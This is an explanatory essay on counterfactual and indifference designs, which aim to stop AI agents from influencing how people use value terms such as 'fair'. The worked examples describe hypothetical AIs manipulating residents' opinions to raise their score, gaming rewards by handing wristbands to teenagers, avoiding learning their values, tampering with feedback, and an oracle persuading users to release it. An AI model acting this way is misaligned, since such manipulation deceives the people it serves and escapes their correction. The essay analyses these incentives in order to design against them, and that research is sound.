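# Defining an AI's value terms by human usage without the AI's influence: counterfactual and indifference designs

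## Why an AI might change what a word means

Counterfactual and indifference designs are two families of proposals for AI agents whose goals contain words such as "fair" or "harm". These words are *value terms*, whose meaning in the AI's goal depends on how people use them. *Usage* is the way a given group of people applies a word to cases. Usage changes over time, and an AI can help change it by talking to people or even just by arranging what they read. If the AI's score depends on what people mean by "fair", shifting their meaning may raise the score faster than treating them fairly does. Both families of designs try to remove the AI's incentive to shift the meaning.

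### Leaving a word to the people who use it

Writing a definition of fairness that nobody can change afterwards would avoid this problem, but few researchers think it would go well. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls coding values directly into an agent very challenging and warns that mistakes could have strongly negative consequences. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe how designers usually discover such mistakes. The designer starts with a simple scoring rule that seems roughly right, the agent finds an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well, and the designer patches the rule and tries again. For example, a housing office that defined "fair" as "longest wait first" might discover the flaw when a family whose home had just burned down was placed at the bottom of the list.

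Residents can apply "fair" to the burned-out family's case even if no one has written a clause for it. Defining the term by their usage lets the AI draw on that ability. If residents come to think they had overlooked something, the AI's goal changes too. Armstrong compares this to the way children pick up values as they grow.

Philosophers of language had already argued that what a word refers to can depend on a community. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, showed that reference can depend on things outside a speaker's head, in that case the chemistry of the local "water". Saul Kripke held that someone who knows almost nothing about Richard Feynman can still refer to him, because the name has come down a chain of speakers (quoted in Speaks 2018, *Kripke's alternative picture of reference*). Burge (1979), in *Individualism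 and the mental*, gives the case closest to "fair". A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because "arthritis" covers only joints. Burge then imagines a community that applies the word more widely, while the patient's body and history stay the same. He argues that in this community the patient's word means something else and the patient has a different belief. Some philosophers dispute this, but a designer can stipulate that "fair" means what residents mean by it. Anything that changes the residents' usage then changes the AI's goal.

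### History, policy and expected utility

Whether an AI would influence how people use a word depends on how it chooses its actions, which decision theory describes in terms of histories and policies. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations an agent has gone through, such as posting a notice, reading forty applications and answering a tenant's question. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible next action, for every possible history. "Always do nothing" is a policy, and so is "hand out leaflets in spring, read the survey in December, then allocate the flats".

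The agents in this literature pick the policy with the highest *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of the agent's goal. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

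The walker cannot affect the rain. In the encyclopedia's set-up, the "states" that help determine an outcome are all outside the decision-maker's control. When an AI's goal contains a value term, the term's meaning plays the same role as the rain, but the AI may well be able to affect it.

### The housing AI

Suppose a housing office wants an AI to allocate flats "fairly", as residents use the word in a survey at the end of the year. The AI sees the survey before it allocates the flats. It can score 4 if residents mean "by need" and 9 if they mean "by waiting time", perhaps because sorting a list by date is easier than judging need. An allocation suited to the wrong reading scores 0.

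If the AI does nothing, residents will mean "by need" with probability 0.8 and "by waiting time" with probability 0.2. The AI can instead run a campaign of leaflets and neighbourhood meetings about people who have queued patiently for years. The campaign lowers the AI's utility by 0.5 and raises the probability of "by waiting time" to 0.9.

The simplest design is *plain deference*, in which a value term means whatever people actually come to mean by it. Because the AI reads the survey first, it always allocates by the right reading and never scores 0. Its expected scores are:

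| | Chance of "by need" (score 4) | Chance of "by waiting time" (score 9) | Cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.0 |
| Campaign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 8.1 − 0.5 = 8.0 |

The AI therefore campaigns. Each percentage point of probability that moves from "by need" to "by waiting time" is worth 0.05 to the AI, so the campaign's seventy-point shift gains it 3.5. Campaigning loses it 0.5, so any shift of more than ten points would be enough to justify the campaign. With the seventy-point shift, the AI would still campaign if the loss were anything below 3.5.

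With a probability of at least 0.7, the AI allocates flats by waiting time to residents who, without its influence, would have taken "fair" to mean "by need". The survey won't show that anything went wrong, because by December most residents sincerely call the allocation fair.

The gap between 4 and 9 alone determines which meaning the AI pushes. If both readings were equally easy to satisfy, the campaign would only waste 0.5. If need were the easier reading, the AI would have a reason to campaign for need. Under plain deference, the AI favours whichever meaning is easiest to score well on, and there is no reason to expect residents to settle on that meaning after thinking it over.

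### An incentive without malice

The calculation doesn't require the AI to bear the residents ill will or to lie. Every leaflet could be accurate, and the people who have waited for years could be real. The AI chooses between two policies by their scores, and one scores 8.0 while the other scores 5.0.

Researchers call this an *incentive*, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines formally. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a feature of the world that its decision affects if choosing that effect separately from the decision's other effects would change the agent's expected utility. The paper's example is a recommender system that picks posts to get clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may gain by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

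They also prove that, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an incentive of this kind is possible exactly when some path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the feature, to its score. In the housing case, the path goes from the campaign to what residents mean by "fair", and from there to the score. With a side effect, no path leads from the feature to the score. If the AI's choice of font on the application form happened to make residents fonder of queues, but their opinions had no bearing on its score, the AI would be changing usage without any incentive to do so. The diagram does not measure how strong an incentive is, so the numbers in the housing example are still useful.

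A campaign is also a fairly crude method, and Armstrong lists subtler ones for an agent that learns its values by asking questions. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until the respondents are tired, phrase a question ambiguously, or lead up to it with a well-chosen hypothetical case. The list also includes bribes, threats, and taking over the communication channel so that the agent answers its own questions.

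An agent that is unsure what to value can sometimes score higher by not finding out. In Armstrong's example, which borrows from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It knows that if it asks, the answer will be "cake", and it will then make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps giving each value a weight of one half, so three deaths are worth 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. Although it knows what the answer would be, it updates its values only on answers it has actually received.

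The housing office probably couldn't avoid the problem by replacing the survey with another source of information about what residents mean. *REALab* (2020) argues that an agent can influence any feedback mechanism, whether people give ratings or demonstrate what they would do themselves, and that a user may later approve of actions they would have rejected before the system influenced them. Better computer security wouldn't be enough either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function, the program that computes its score. The housing office's AI could do this by influencing residents' opinions, even if the servers and the program's code were secure.

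Designers can also create the incentive without noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing training methods assume people's preferences are fixed, which can reward systems for changing what users want. The paper also compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. All eight either tend towards undesirable influence or are too risk-averse, which is a reason to expect that any remedy will have drawbacks.

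### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and Leike's paper uses two terms to classify the ways an agent can learn its goal. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can shift the expected result in a direction it prefers, as the housing AI does when its campaign raises the chance of "by waiting time" from 0.2 to 0.9. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts the agent cannot change, as it would if "fair" meant what residents wrote in a survey that closed before anyone switched the AI on.

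Armstrong and colleagues illustrate rigging with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and who decides which by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who knows this picks the career by picking the parent, and learns little from the answer. Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. The housing AI similarly gives up 0.5, a pure loss on either reading of "fair", only to choose between the readings.

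The same behaviour appeared in simple agents trained on a small grid with money at one spot, a stethoscope at another and the parents off to the sides. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The trained agent avoided both and went straight for the money. This earned 4.9 by the agent's own reward estimate, which still gave each career a weight of one half, but −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which was the correct one. This was a toy experiment with a few dozen possible states, but ordinary reward maximisation produced the behaviour without anyone building in a preference for manipulation.

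An early survey would make the housing AI's learning uninfluenceable, which may be good enough for some purposes. But it would also fix the meaning of "fair" on the day the survey closed. If the residents noticed in June that everyone had forgotten about wheelchair users, they couldn't add this to the AI's goal. Armstrong and colleagues expect this conflict to be general. They think a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Yet a large part of the case for relying on usage was that people could correct the AI later.

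One remedy is a *counterfactual definition*, in which "fair" means what residents would have meant by it at the end of the year if the AI had followed a stated default policy, such as running no campaign. The other is *compensation*, which uses the residents' actual answer but corrects the AI's utility so that the AI expects neither gain nor loss when that answer changes its values.

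## Defining a term by what people would have meant had the AI not acted

A counterfactual definition lets the residents determine what "fair" means but prevents the AI from influencing it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a new agent that has to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that function, so it can only find out what it is. If the agent instead had to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour, it could write its own and put it there.

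Now suppose the agent has to maximise the reward function that someone would have put in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put in its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have held. So the agent again can't change its goal, even though the reward function would be written in the future.

The counterfactual envelope improves on the hour-old envelope, which reflects only what residents meant before the AI started. Residents can now keep changing their minds until December. If a newspaper series about homeless families changes how they use "fair" in August, that change counts because it would have happened without the AI. We can call such changes *natural drift*.

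Nick Bostrom made a related suggestion in 2014, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses. People would write down their values, put them in an envelope and hide it, and the agent would use any evidence it could find to work out what they had written.

### The construction

Armstrong and colleagues turn the envelope into a method that works for any process by which an agent learns its goal. The method needs a *default policy*, which is the behaviour the AI follows in the imagined world, and a list of possible environments. An environment is a full hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent, giving the probability of each next observation after any history and action. One environment might be a town whose residents will settle on "by need" unless someone campaigns, and another might be a town where they will settle on "by waiting time" whether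 or not anyone campaigns. The AI doesn't know which town it is in, but it assigns a probability to each.

For every environment, imagine the AI following the default policy from beginning to end. This produces a range of possible histories, each with some probability. Apply the original learning process to each of them (here, "read the December survey") and see which reward function comes out. Then weight the results by how likely the AI thinks each environment is:

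P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) · Σ_g P(g | π₀, μ) · P(R | g, ρ)

The left-hand side is the probability that R is the AI's true goal, given h, the AI's actual history so far. R is a candidate reward function, such as "score allocations by need". P(μ | h) is the probability the AI assigns to a possible environment μ given that history. P(g | π₀, μ) is the probability of a complete history g if the AI follows the default policy π₀ in environment μ. P(R | g, ρ) is the probability that the original learning process ρ settles on R after history g.

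The policy that the AI really follows, π, is missing from the inner sum, which mentions only the default policy. It could still get in through h, because the AI's actions affect what it sees and therefore what it believes about the environment. But an agent that reasons correctly can't expect to move its own beliefs in a direction of its choosing. Suppose the housing AI holds a focus group in spring. If half the possible outcomes would raise its probability for "by need" from 0.8 to 0.95, the other half must lower it to 0.65, because the average has to stay at 0.8. The same goes for any other policy. Averaged over all the histories that π might produce, P(μ | h) comes back to P(μ), the belief the AI started with, and the expected result is

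Σ_μ P(μ) · Σ_g P(g | π₀, μ) · P(R | g, ρ)

This expression no longer contains π, so every policy has the same expected result and the agent can't rig the process. The process also meets the stricter condition of being uninfluenceable, because the answer in each environment is a fixed fact that the AI can only discover.

A chess example from the same paper shows why the stricter condition is worth having. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing how the colours are assigned. Each reward rule has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so by the definition the process isn't riggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, and it will choose to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. With "don't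 swap" as the default policy, the coin alone would determine the reward, and swapping would achieve nothing.

### The parents and the careers

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on the grid version of the banker-or-doctor choice, which is four squares by three. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east, with the money directly north and the stethoscope directly south. The money is still worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

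A standard agent takes its career from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into a wall, where the episode ends. Its correct career is therefore whatever the mother would say. Both agents learned through Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results.

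| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, judged by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 |
| Always the same answer, either one equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", the counterfactual agent takes one step north and collects the money. The standard agent also aims for the money, but its goal becomes "banker" only once the mother has said so, so it spends five turns on a trip to ask her, even though it already knows her answer. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them and takes the money, as described earlier, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope.

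If all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father, because he is closer, and by its own measure earns 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then ends up with −0.3, so its average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and earns 5.0.

In the last row the counterfactual agent, too, asks the father, because his answer is now as good as the mother's and he is nearer. So the agent looks for the evidence that is easiest to get about what its default policy would have led to. It doesn't have to carry out that policy, or even talk to the person it would have consulted under it.

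These scores are all based on the mother being right, because Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the default policy gives the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual agent consistently pursues the goal its default picks out, but not that the default was a good choice. If the default had been to walk to the father, the standard agent in the third row would have earned a true score of 5.2, the same as the counterfactual agent, without changing its behaviour. Choosing a default is a separate problem, which researchers also face when they try to penalise AI side effects.

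### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a case where the default is easier to defend. A concert venue sells alcohol, and half of its customers are under 18. A robot at the door gives out wristbands for adults and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, it can either judge age by looks, which is right two times out of three, or ask for ID. A human then checks the ID of one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, and corrects the wristband if it is wrong.

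The robot loses 1 point whenever it asks for ID, since customers dislike the hassle, and 1 point whenever a human finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but together they reward the robot for giving everyone a wristband. It expects 0.99 points per customer if it does that, and about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult. A human catches the robot doing this with only one customer in 200. The robot therefore gives every teenager a wristband and then sells them drinks.

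"Has a wristband" serves as the value term here. It decides what counts as a proper sale, and the robot can change who it applies to. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, the *policy counterfactual*, makes the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. This is an earlier version of the envelope construction that sums over possible starting states of the world instead of environments. The agent can't rig the reward because the formula multiplies the probability of each starting state, given what the agent has seen, by what the default policy would lead to from that state, and neither factor depends on the agent's future policy.

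The people who would have a wristband after an ID check are the adults, and the robot can't change who is an adult. Giving a teenager a wristband therefore no longer makes the teenager a customer. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot will give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

A default policy only has to correctly determine who counts as an adult. The robot never has to follow it, so designers can choose one that is slow and expensive. Always checking ID can therefore serve as the default, even though following it would be a bad policy, with an expected score of −1 per customer.

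However, the robot isn't as accurate as the default. For a customer who looks adult, asking for ID has an expected score of −1/3 and going by looks has an expected score of +1/3, so the robot goes by looks. A third of the teenagers look adult, and nearly all of those will get a drink. The design removes the robot's reason to manipulate the wristbands, but the robot still makes mistakes, and the rewards give it little reason to avoid them.

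### The housing AI under a counterfactual definition

"Fair" is harder to define than "adult", because no document like an ID card can show whether something is fair. Armstrong's *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* (2016) proposed using the counterfactual approach for goals stated in ordinary language, such as "increase human happiness". The AI would follow the meaning that a learning algorithm with no goal other than learning would have established for the phrase.

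The post also lists what could go wrong. The learning algorithm would have to work well and, in particular, avoid changing how people understand the words. If it interviewed residents with leading questions, the imagined usage would be as distorted as the real one. It would also need some protection against concluding that the simplest reading is always the best. Since people don't yet know what these words mean in unfamiliar situations, the learner would have to extrapolate. One reader asked why it should be easier to predict what a learner would infer in a situation that never happens than what people would decide after thinking for a very long time.

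A modest default offers at least a partial answer, because the AI may be able to observe what the default leads to. Suppose the housing AI's default is to run no campaign, which leaves the probabilities at 0.8 for "by need" and 0.2 for "by waiting time". If the AI does run no campaign, the actual survey is the same as the imagined one, and the AI expects 5.0, as it did under plain deference.

If the AI campaigns, the actual survey changes but those weights don't. Suppose the swayed survey gives no information about what residents would otherwise have said. The AI then has to choose a reading using the weights alone. Allocating by need has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and allocating by waiting time has an expected value of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The AI chooses need and expects 2.7 after subtracting 0.5 for the campaign. Under plain deference, the same campaign was worth 8.0.

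| | What the AI knows when it allocates | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | The residents' uninfluenced answer | 5.0 |
| Campaign, survey now uninformative | Only the starting odds | 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7 |
| Campaign, answer known from another source | The residents' uninfluenced answer | 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

A swayed survey would probably carry some information about what residents would have said without the campaign, but a small amount doesn't help the AI choose better. Suppose the campaign only ever moves residents towards "by waiting time". If they still answer "by need", the AI can be sure they would have given that answer anyway. If they answer "by waiting time", the probability that they would have done so without the campaign rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Allocating by waiting time is the better choice only when that probability is above 4/13, or about 0.31. The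 AI therefore allocates by need either way and still expects 2.7.

Campaigning leaves the AI with 2.7 points instead of 5.0. The campaign itself accounts for 0.5 of the 2.3-point difference, and the lost information accounts for the other 1.8. So the AI no longer has a reason to campaign, and it now also has a reason to leave the evidence alone, because an honest survey is worth 1.8 points to it.

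That second reason isn't very robust. If the AI could learn the uninfluenced answer another way, perhaps from interviews it had already read, it would lose nothing by spoiling the survey, and only the 0.5 would keep it from running the campaign. The reason is weakest for an AI that is very good at predicting people, which loses the least by influencing them.

### Learning from real feedback about an imagined world

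Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe in more detail how an agent could use actual feedback as evidence about imagined feedback. Their design, *counterfactual reward modelling*, is for an agent that receives feedback from a user while it acts. The default is a "safe policy", which developers might train in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but still worse than a human. To evaluate a plan, the agent does the following:

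1. It predicts the states of the world and the feedback that the plan will lead to.
2. From these it infers what the user wants, and then predicts the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy.
3. It gives this imagined feedback to an ordinary reward model, a program that turns feedback into a reward function.
4. It scores the plan's actual states with that reward function.

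In one example, an expert and a fool both give feedback to an agent in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The expert reports what the user really wants. The fool approves of rocks and diamonds alike, so an agent that trusted all feedback could raise its score by asking the fool. The safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where only the expert is within reach. Once the agent has explored the whole grid and talked to both, it knows the map and can work out that it would have met only the expert under the safe policy. It therefore scores its plans by the expert's feedback.

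Step 2 relies on Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals, in which evidence from what happened can update beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. Everitt and Hutter draw this as a diagram with two copies of most variables, one actual and one imagined. The reward depends on the actual states and the imagined feedback. Actual feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. By the path test described earlier, the agent has no incentive to push the feedback towards a particular answer, but it does have an incentive to make the feedback more informative.

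They expect some good behavior to follow. The agent should have an incentive to keep the user able to give feedback, because it needs the data. It should treat new feedback as a reason to revise its goal. Because its goal may change, it might also be less likely to set up other agents that it couldn't redirect later. All of this requires the agent to have a model good enough to connect the user's actual feedback with the imagined feedback. If the model treated them as unrelated, the user's actual feedback would have no effect on the agent's goal.

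Another approach would skip the imagined feedback and try to infer directly what the user wants. The designer would then have to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes in every situation, including ones where the agent has tampered with the feedback. In counterfactual reward modelling, the reward model doesn't have to correct its input for tampering, because a safe policy produced it. That makes step 3 easier, but step 2 still requires a model of how tampering distorts feedback whenever the agent learns from feedback it may have affected. Everitt and Hutter think the two approaches probably need about the same amount of computation. It is also unclear whether "what would have happened under the safe policy" is well defined for an agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about.

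### Influence without a motive

An AI with no reason to change people's usage may still change it as a side effect. Suppose the housing AI could introduce an app that adds 2 to the AI's score whatever "fair" means. The app also shows everyone's place in the queue, which makes residents fonder of queues and so makes the survey useless as evidence. The AI would expect a score of 3.2 + 2 = 5.2 with the app and 5.0 without it, so it would introduce the app even though it gains nothing from the change in residents' opinions.

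*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) examines this problem in a closely related design by Ryan Carey and colleagues. That design would score the click-seeking recommender system described earlier on the clicks it would get if users had kept their original opinions.

A comment on the post gives a case where this works. A website suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time and on a panda post 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts get 2.0 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary system would show pandas. If the system has to calculate as though opinions never change, the expected total for five panda posts falls to about 0.66, so it shows cats.

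But if every available post changed people's opinions, the system would change them whatever it chose. Armstrong and Gorman also describe a subtler failure, in a system that matches new players with opponents in a mobile game. To sell an expensive, flashy sword that is no better than a plain one, the system can match a beginner with a strong player who carries it. The beginner loses, blames the sword and buys one. Scoring the system by the beginner's original ranking of the swords may not prevent this, because a match also teaches the beginner about the game in general, and the system can still profit from that. If this knowledge and the sword rankings tend to change together, a system that steers the knowledge can end up behaving just as if it were manipulating the rankings.

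In reply, the designers agreed that removing an incentive doesn't rule out influence as a side effect. So fixing the meaning of "fair" isn't enough for the housing office. If the AI's score also depended on how many residents appealed against their allocation, the AI could raise it by persuading them that its allocations were fair, which would change how they use the word.

### Giving people back actual control

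Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a more basic drawback of the policy counterfactual. It isn't useful if people want to control the agent in the actual world, because the agent's goal depends on an event in an imagined one. Suppose a teenager has a fake ID good enough to deceive the robot, but a member of staff spots the fake and takes the teenager's wristband away. The teenager would still have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, so the robot's definition counts the teenager as a proper customer. The robot goes on serving the teenager unless the removal changes its estimate of what its own ID check would have shown.

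The same would apply if the residents met in December and voted to change what "fair" means. The AI would treat the vote as evidence about how they would have used the word without its influence. If it were confident they would never have voted that way on their own, the vote would not change its goal. Even if the AI were right about this, the residents might still want the vote to count.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose the *causal counterfactual*, which again uses the actual wristband. It scores the robot only on the 1 per cent of customers whose ID a human checks at random. The robot gains 1 for serving a customer the human found to be an adult, and loses 1 for serving one the human found to be underage. The robot usually can't tell who has been checked, because a human who finds the right wristband leaves no trace.

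At the door, the robot can't affect anyone's age or whom the humans pick, so giving out extra wristbands can't increase its expected earnings at the bar. It goes by looks to keep its penalties low. At the bar, it sees whether the customer has a wristband. If a human had checked this customer and found a teenager, the wristband would be gone. So when the customer has a wristband, only the case where a human found an adult affects the robot's score, and it should serve the drink. When there is no wristband, only the case where a human found a teenager counts, and it should refuse. The teenager with the fake ID gets no more drinks once the member of staff has taken the wristband away.

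Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version of this result under four assumptions. The agent cannot make the scored events more or less likely, and those events are independent of the rewards attached to them. Each scored event is no more likely than the real-world condition it stands in for, here having or not having a wristband. The agent can never rule out all the scored events at once.

The design makes the stakes very small. For a customer who looks adult and has a wristband, the probability that a human has checked them and found them to be an adult is 2/299, or about 0.7 per cent. Serving that customer is therefore worth less than 0.01 to the robot, down from 1. If the time spent pouring a drink reduced its reward by even 0.01, it would stop serving. The venue could multiply the bar reward to compensate, but it would have to choose roughly the right multiplier.

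The housing office could try something similar. There would be a 1 per cent chance that a panel of residents decides what "fair" means and the office publishes the panel's verdict in place of the survey result. The AI's allocation would count towards its score only in that case. Since the AI couldn't tell whether it was reading the panel's verdict or the survey result, it would follow whatever the office published.

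A campaign can change how the panel uses "fair", whereas a robot can't change anyone's age. If the panel's members had read the leaflets, the AI would still gain from campaigning, though only a hundredth as much. In this example the AI wouldn't campaign, because the gain of 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 is far less than the 0.5 it would lose by doing so, but it would still campaign if the loss were below 0.035. Removing the motive entirely requires a check by people whom the AI hasn't influenced. This is easier to arrange if the AI's only output is an answer to a question, because then the office can sometimes hide the answer from everyone.

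## Oracles scored only when nobody reads their answers

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. It can't hold neighbourhood meetings, but its answers may influence people just as much. If the housing office asks an oracle how residents will use "fair" in December and publishes the answer, some residents may start using the word differently. An oracle scored on accuracy can then succeed either by predicting usage or by changing it.

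In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could send at least one message that would get its users to release it. Release would earn it the highest possible reward, so it sends that message. If its users switched it off after every answer and never read the answers, it would have no motive to send that message, but it would also have no reason to give a useful answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem by hiding answers only occasionally and scoring the oracle only on those occasions.

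### How the design works

1. The office asks about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as the share of residents who will call a lottery for flats fair in the December survey.
2. The oracle gives an answer o, such as 40 per cent.
3. A random device that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether an *erasure event* E occurs. The probability is small, perhaps 1 per cent.
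4. If E occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the survey, scores the answer against the result and ends the episode.
5. If E doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the office switches it off. Only then does anyone read the answer.

The oracle's reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is the rule for scoring the answer. S has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. The absolute error wouldn't work. If F will be 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, its expected value is 4, but an oracle penalised by absolute error does best by answering 0.

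Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general recipe. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, the following is a proper scoring rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The oracle's expected score is the height, at the expected value of F, of the tangent to the curve g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by answering with the expected value of F. With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which is the negative squared error plus F², a term that doesn't contain o.

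To find the best answer under this design, take the expected reward with the negative squared error as S, writing 𝔼 for expected value to keep it apart from the erasure event E:

𝔼(R) = P(E) · [ −Var(F | E) − (𝔼(F | E) − o)² ]

The random device fixes P(E). The variance and the expected value of F given an erasure don't depend on o, because nobody reads o when an erasure occurs. So the answer affects only the last term, and the oracle maximises its reward by answering 𝔼(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer.

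When users read every answer from an ordinary oracle, both the expected value and the variance of F can depend on o, so the oracle can gain by giving an answer that makes residents easier to predict. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing that way, because nobody reads its answer when there is an erasure, and its reward is zero otherwise.

### Acting as if nobody will read the answer

The counterfactual oracle behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke, in their work on indifference methods, call this *effective disbelief* and explain it with a coin. Someone who is sure the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone without that belief will do the same if they receive a fixed payoff on heads however they bet, because their bet then makes a difference only if the coin lands tails.

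More generally, let Z be an event whose probability the agent can't affect. Suppose the agent gets a constant c if Z happens and its normal reward if Z doesn't. The value of any policy is then P(Z) · c, plus P(not Z) times the expected reward if Z doesn't happen. Since c and the two probabilities are the same for every policy, the agent ranks policies as it would if it thought Z were impossible. For the oracle, Z is "someone reads the answer" and c is zero.

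The oracle therefore doesn't need any false beliefs. It can know that people read 99 answers out of 100. In theory, a small chance of erasure doesn't weaken its incentive, because unlike the wristband robot, it has no other source of reward.

The proof requires that the oracle can't affect the random device. Negative squared error is never above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so and score zero every time. If the developers added a constant to make the scores positive, it would try to cause erasures instead.

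### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and consumers react, and the company earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

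The network learned only from erased episodes. Its mean squared error fell to zero on those episodes but stayed positive on the others. If a company would earn b without a prediction, a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts b. Publishing that prediction raises the company's earnings to 1.3b, so the prediction is too low by 0.3b. The mean squared error from this gap is about 19 across the 26 companies.

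An oracle scored on its published predictions would instead look for a prediction that comes true once people have read it. For the company that would have earned 6, that prediction, p, must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (counterfactual oracle) | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 (self-confirming) | 6 | 10.5 |

The self-confirming oracle is exactly right and raises the company's profit by 75 per cent. The counterfactual oracle is wrong by 1.8 and raises the profit by 30 per cent. So the counterfactual oracle's answers still affect the world, but it doesn't choose them for their effects.

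### Asking what residents will call fair

Someone trying to define a value term may want exactly the number that the counterfactual oracle gives, even though an investor would see the error of 1.8 as a defect.

Suppose the office will count the lottery as fair if most residents would call it fair without hearing a forecast, and that 40 per cent would. If the office publishes a forecast above 50 per cent, undecided residents join what looks like the majority and the share rises to 70 per cent. If it publishes one below 50 per cent, the share falls to 30 per cent. An ordinary oracle would be right if it answered either 30 or 70, so it could effectively decide whether most residents call the lottery fair. The counterfactual oracle answers 40. Once the office publishes this, the share falls to 30 per cent. The answer was therefore a poor forecast, but it correctly described how residents would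 have used the word if they had heard no forecast.

Suppose the office asks again a year later, and residents have kept their new opinions. Without another forecast, 30 per cent would call the lottery fair, so the oracle correctly answers 30. Erasing this second answer can't restore the 40 per cent, because the first answer helped lower the figure to 30. Erasure removes the effect of one answer but leaves the effects of every earlier answer that residents read, and of everything other AIs have told them about queues, need and lotteries. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of erasure, residents will have read about 99 per cent of the oracle's earlier answers.

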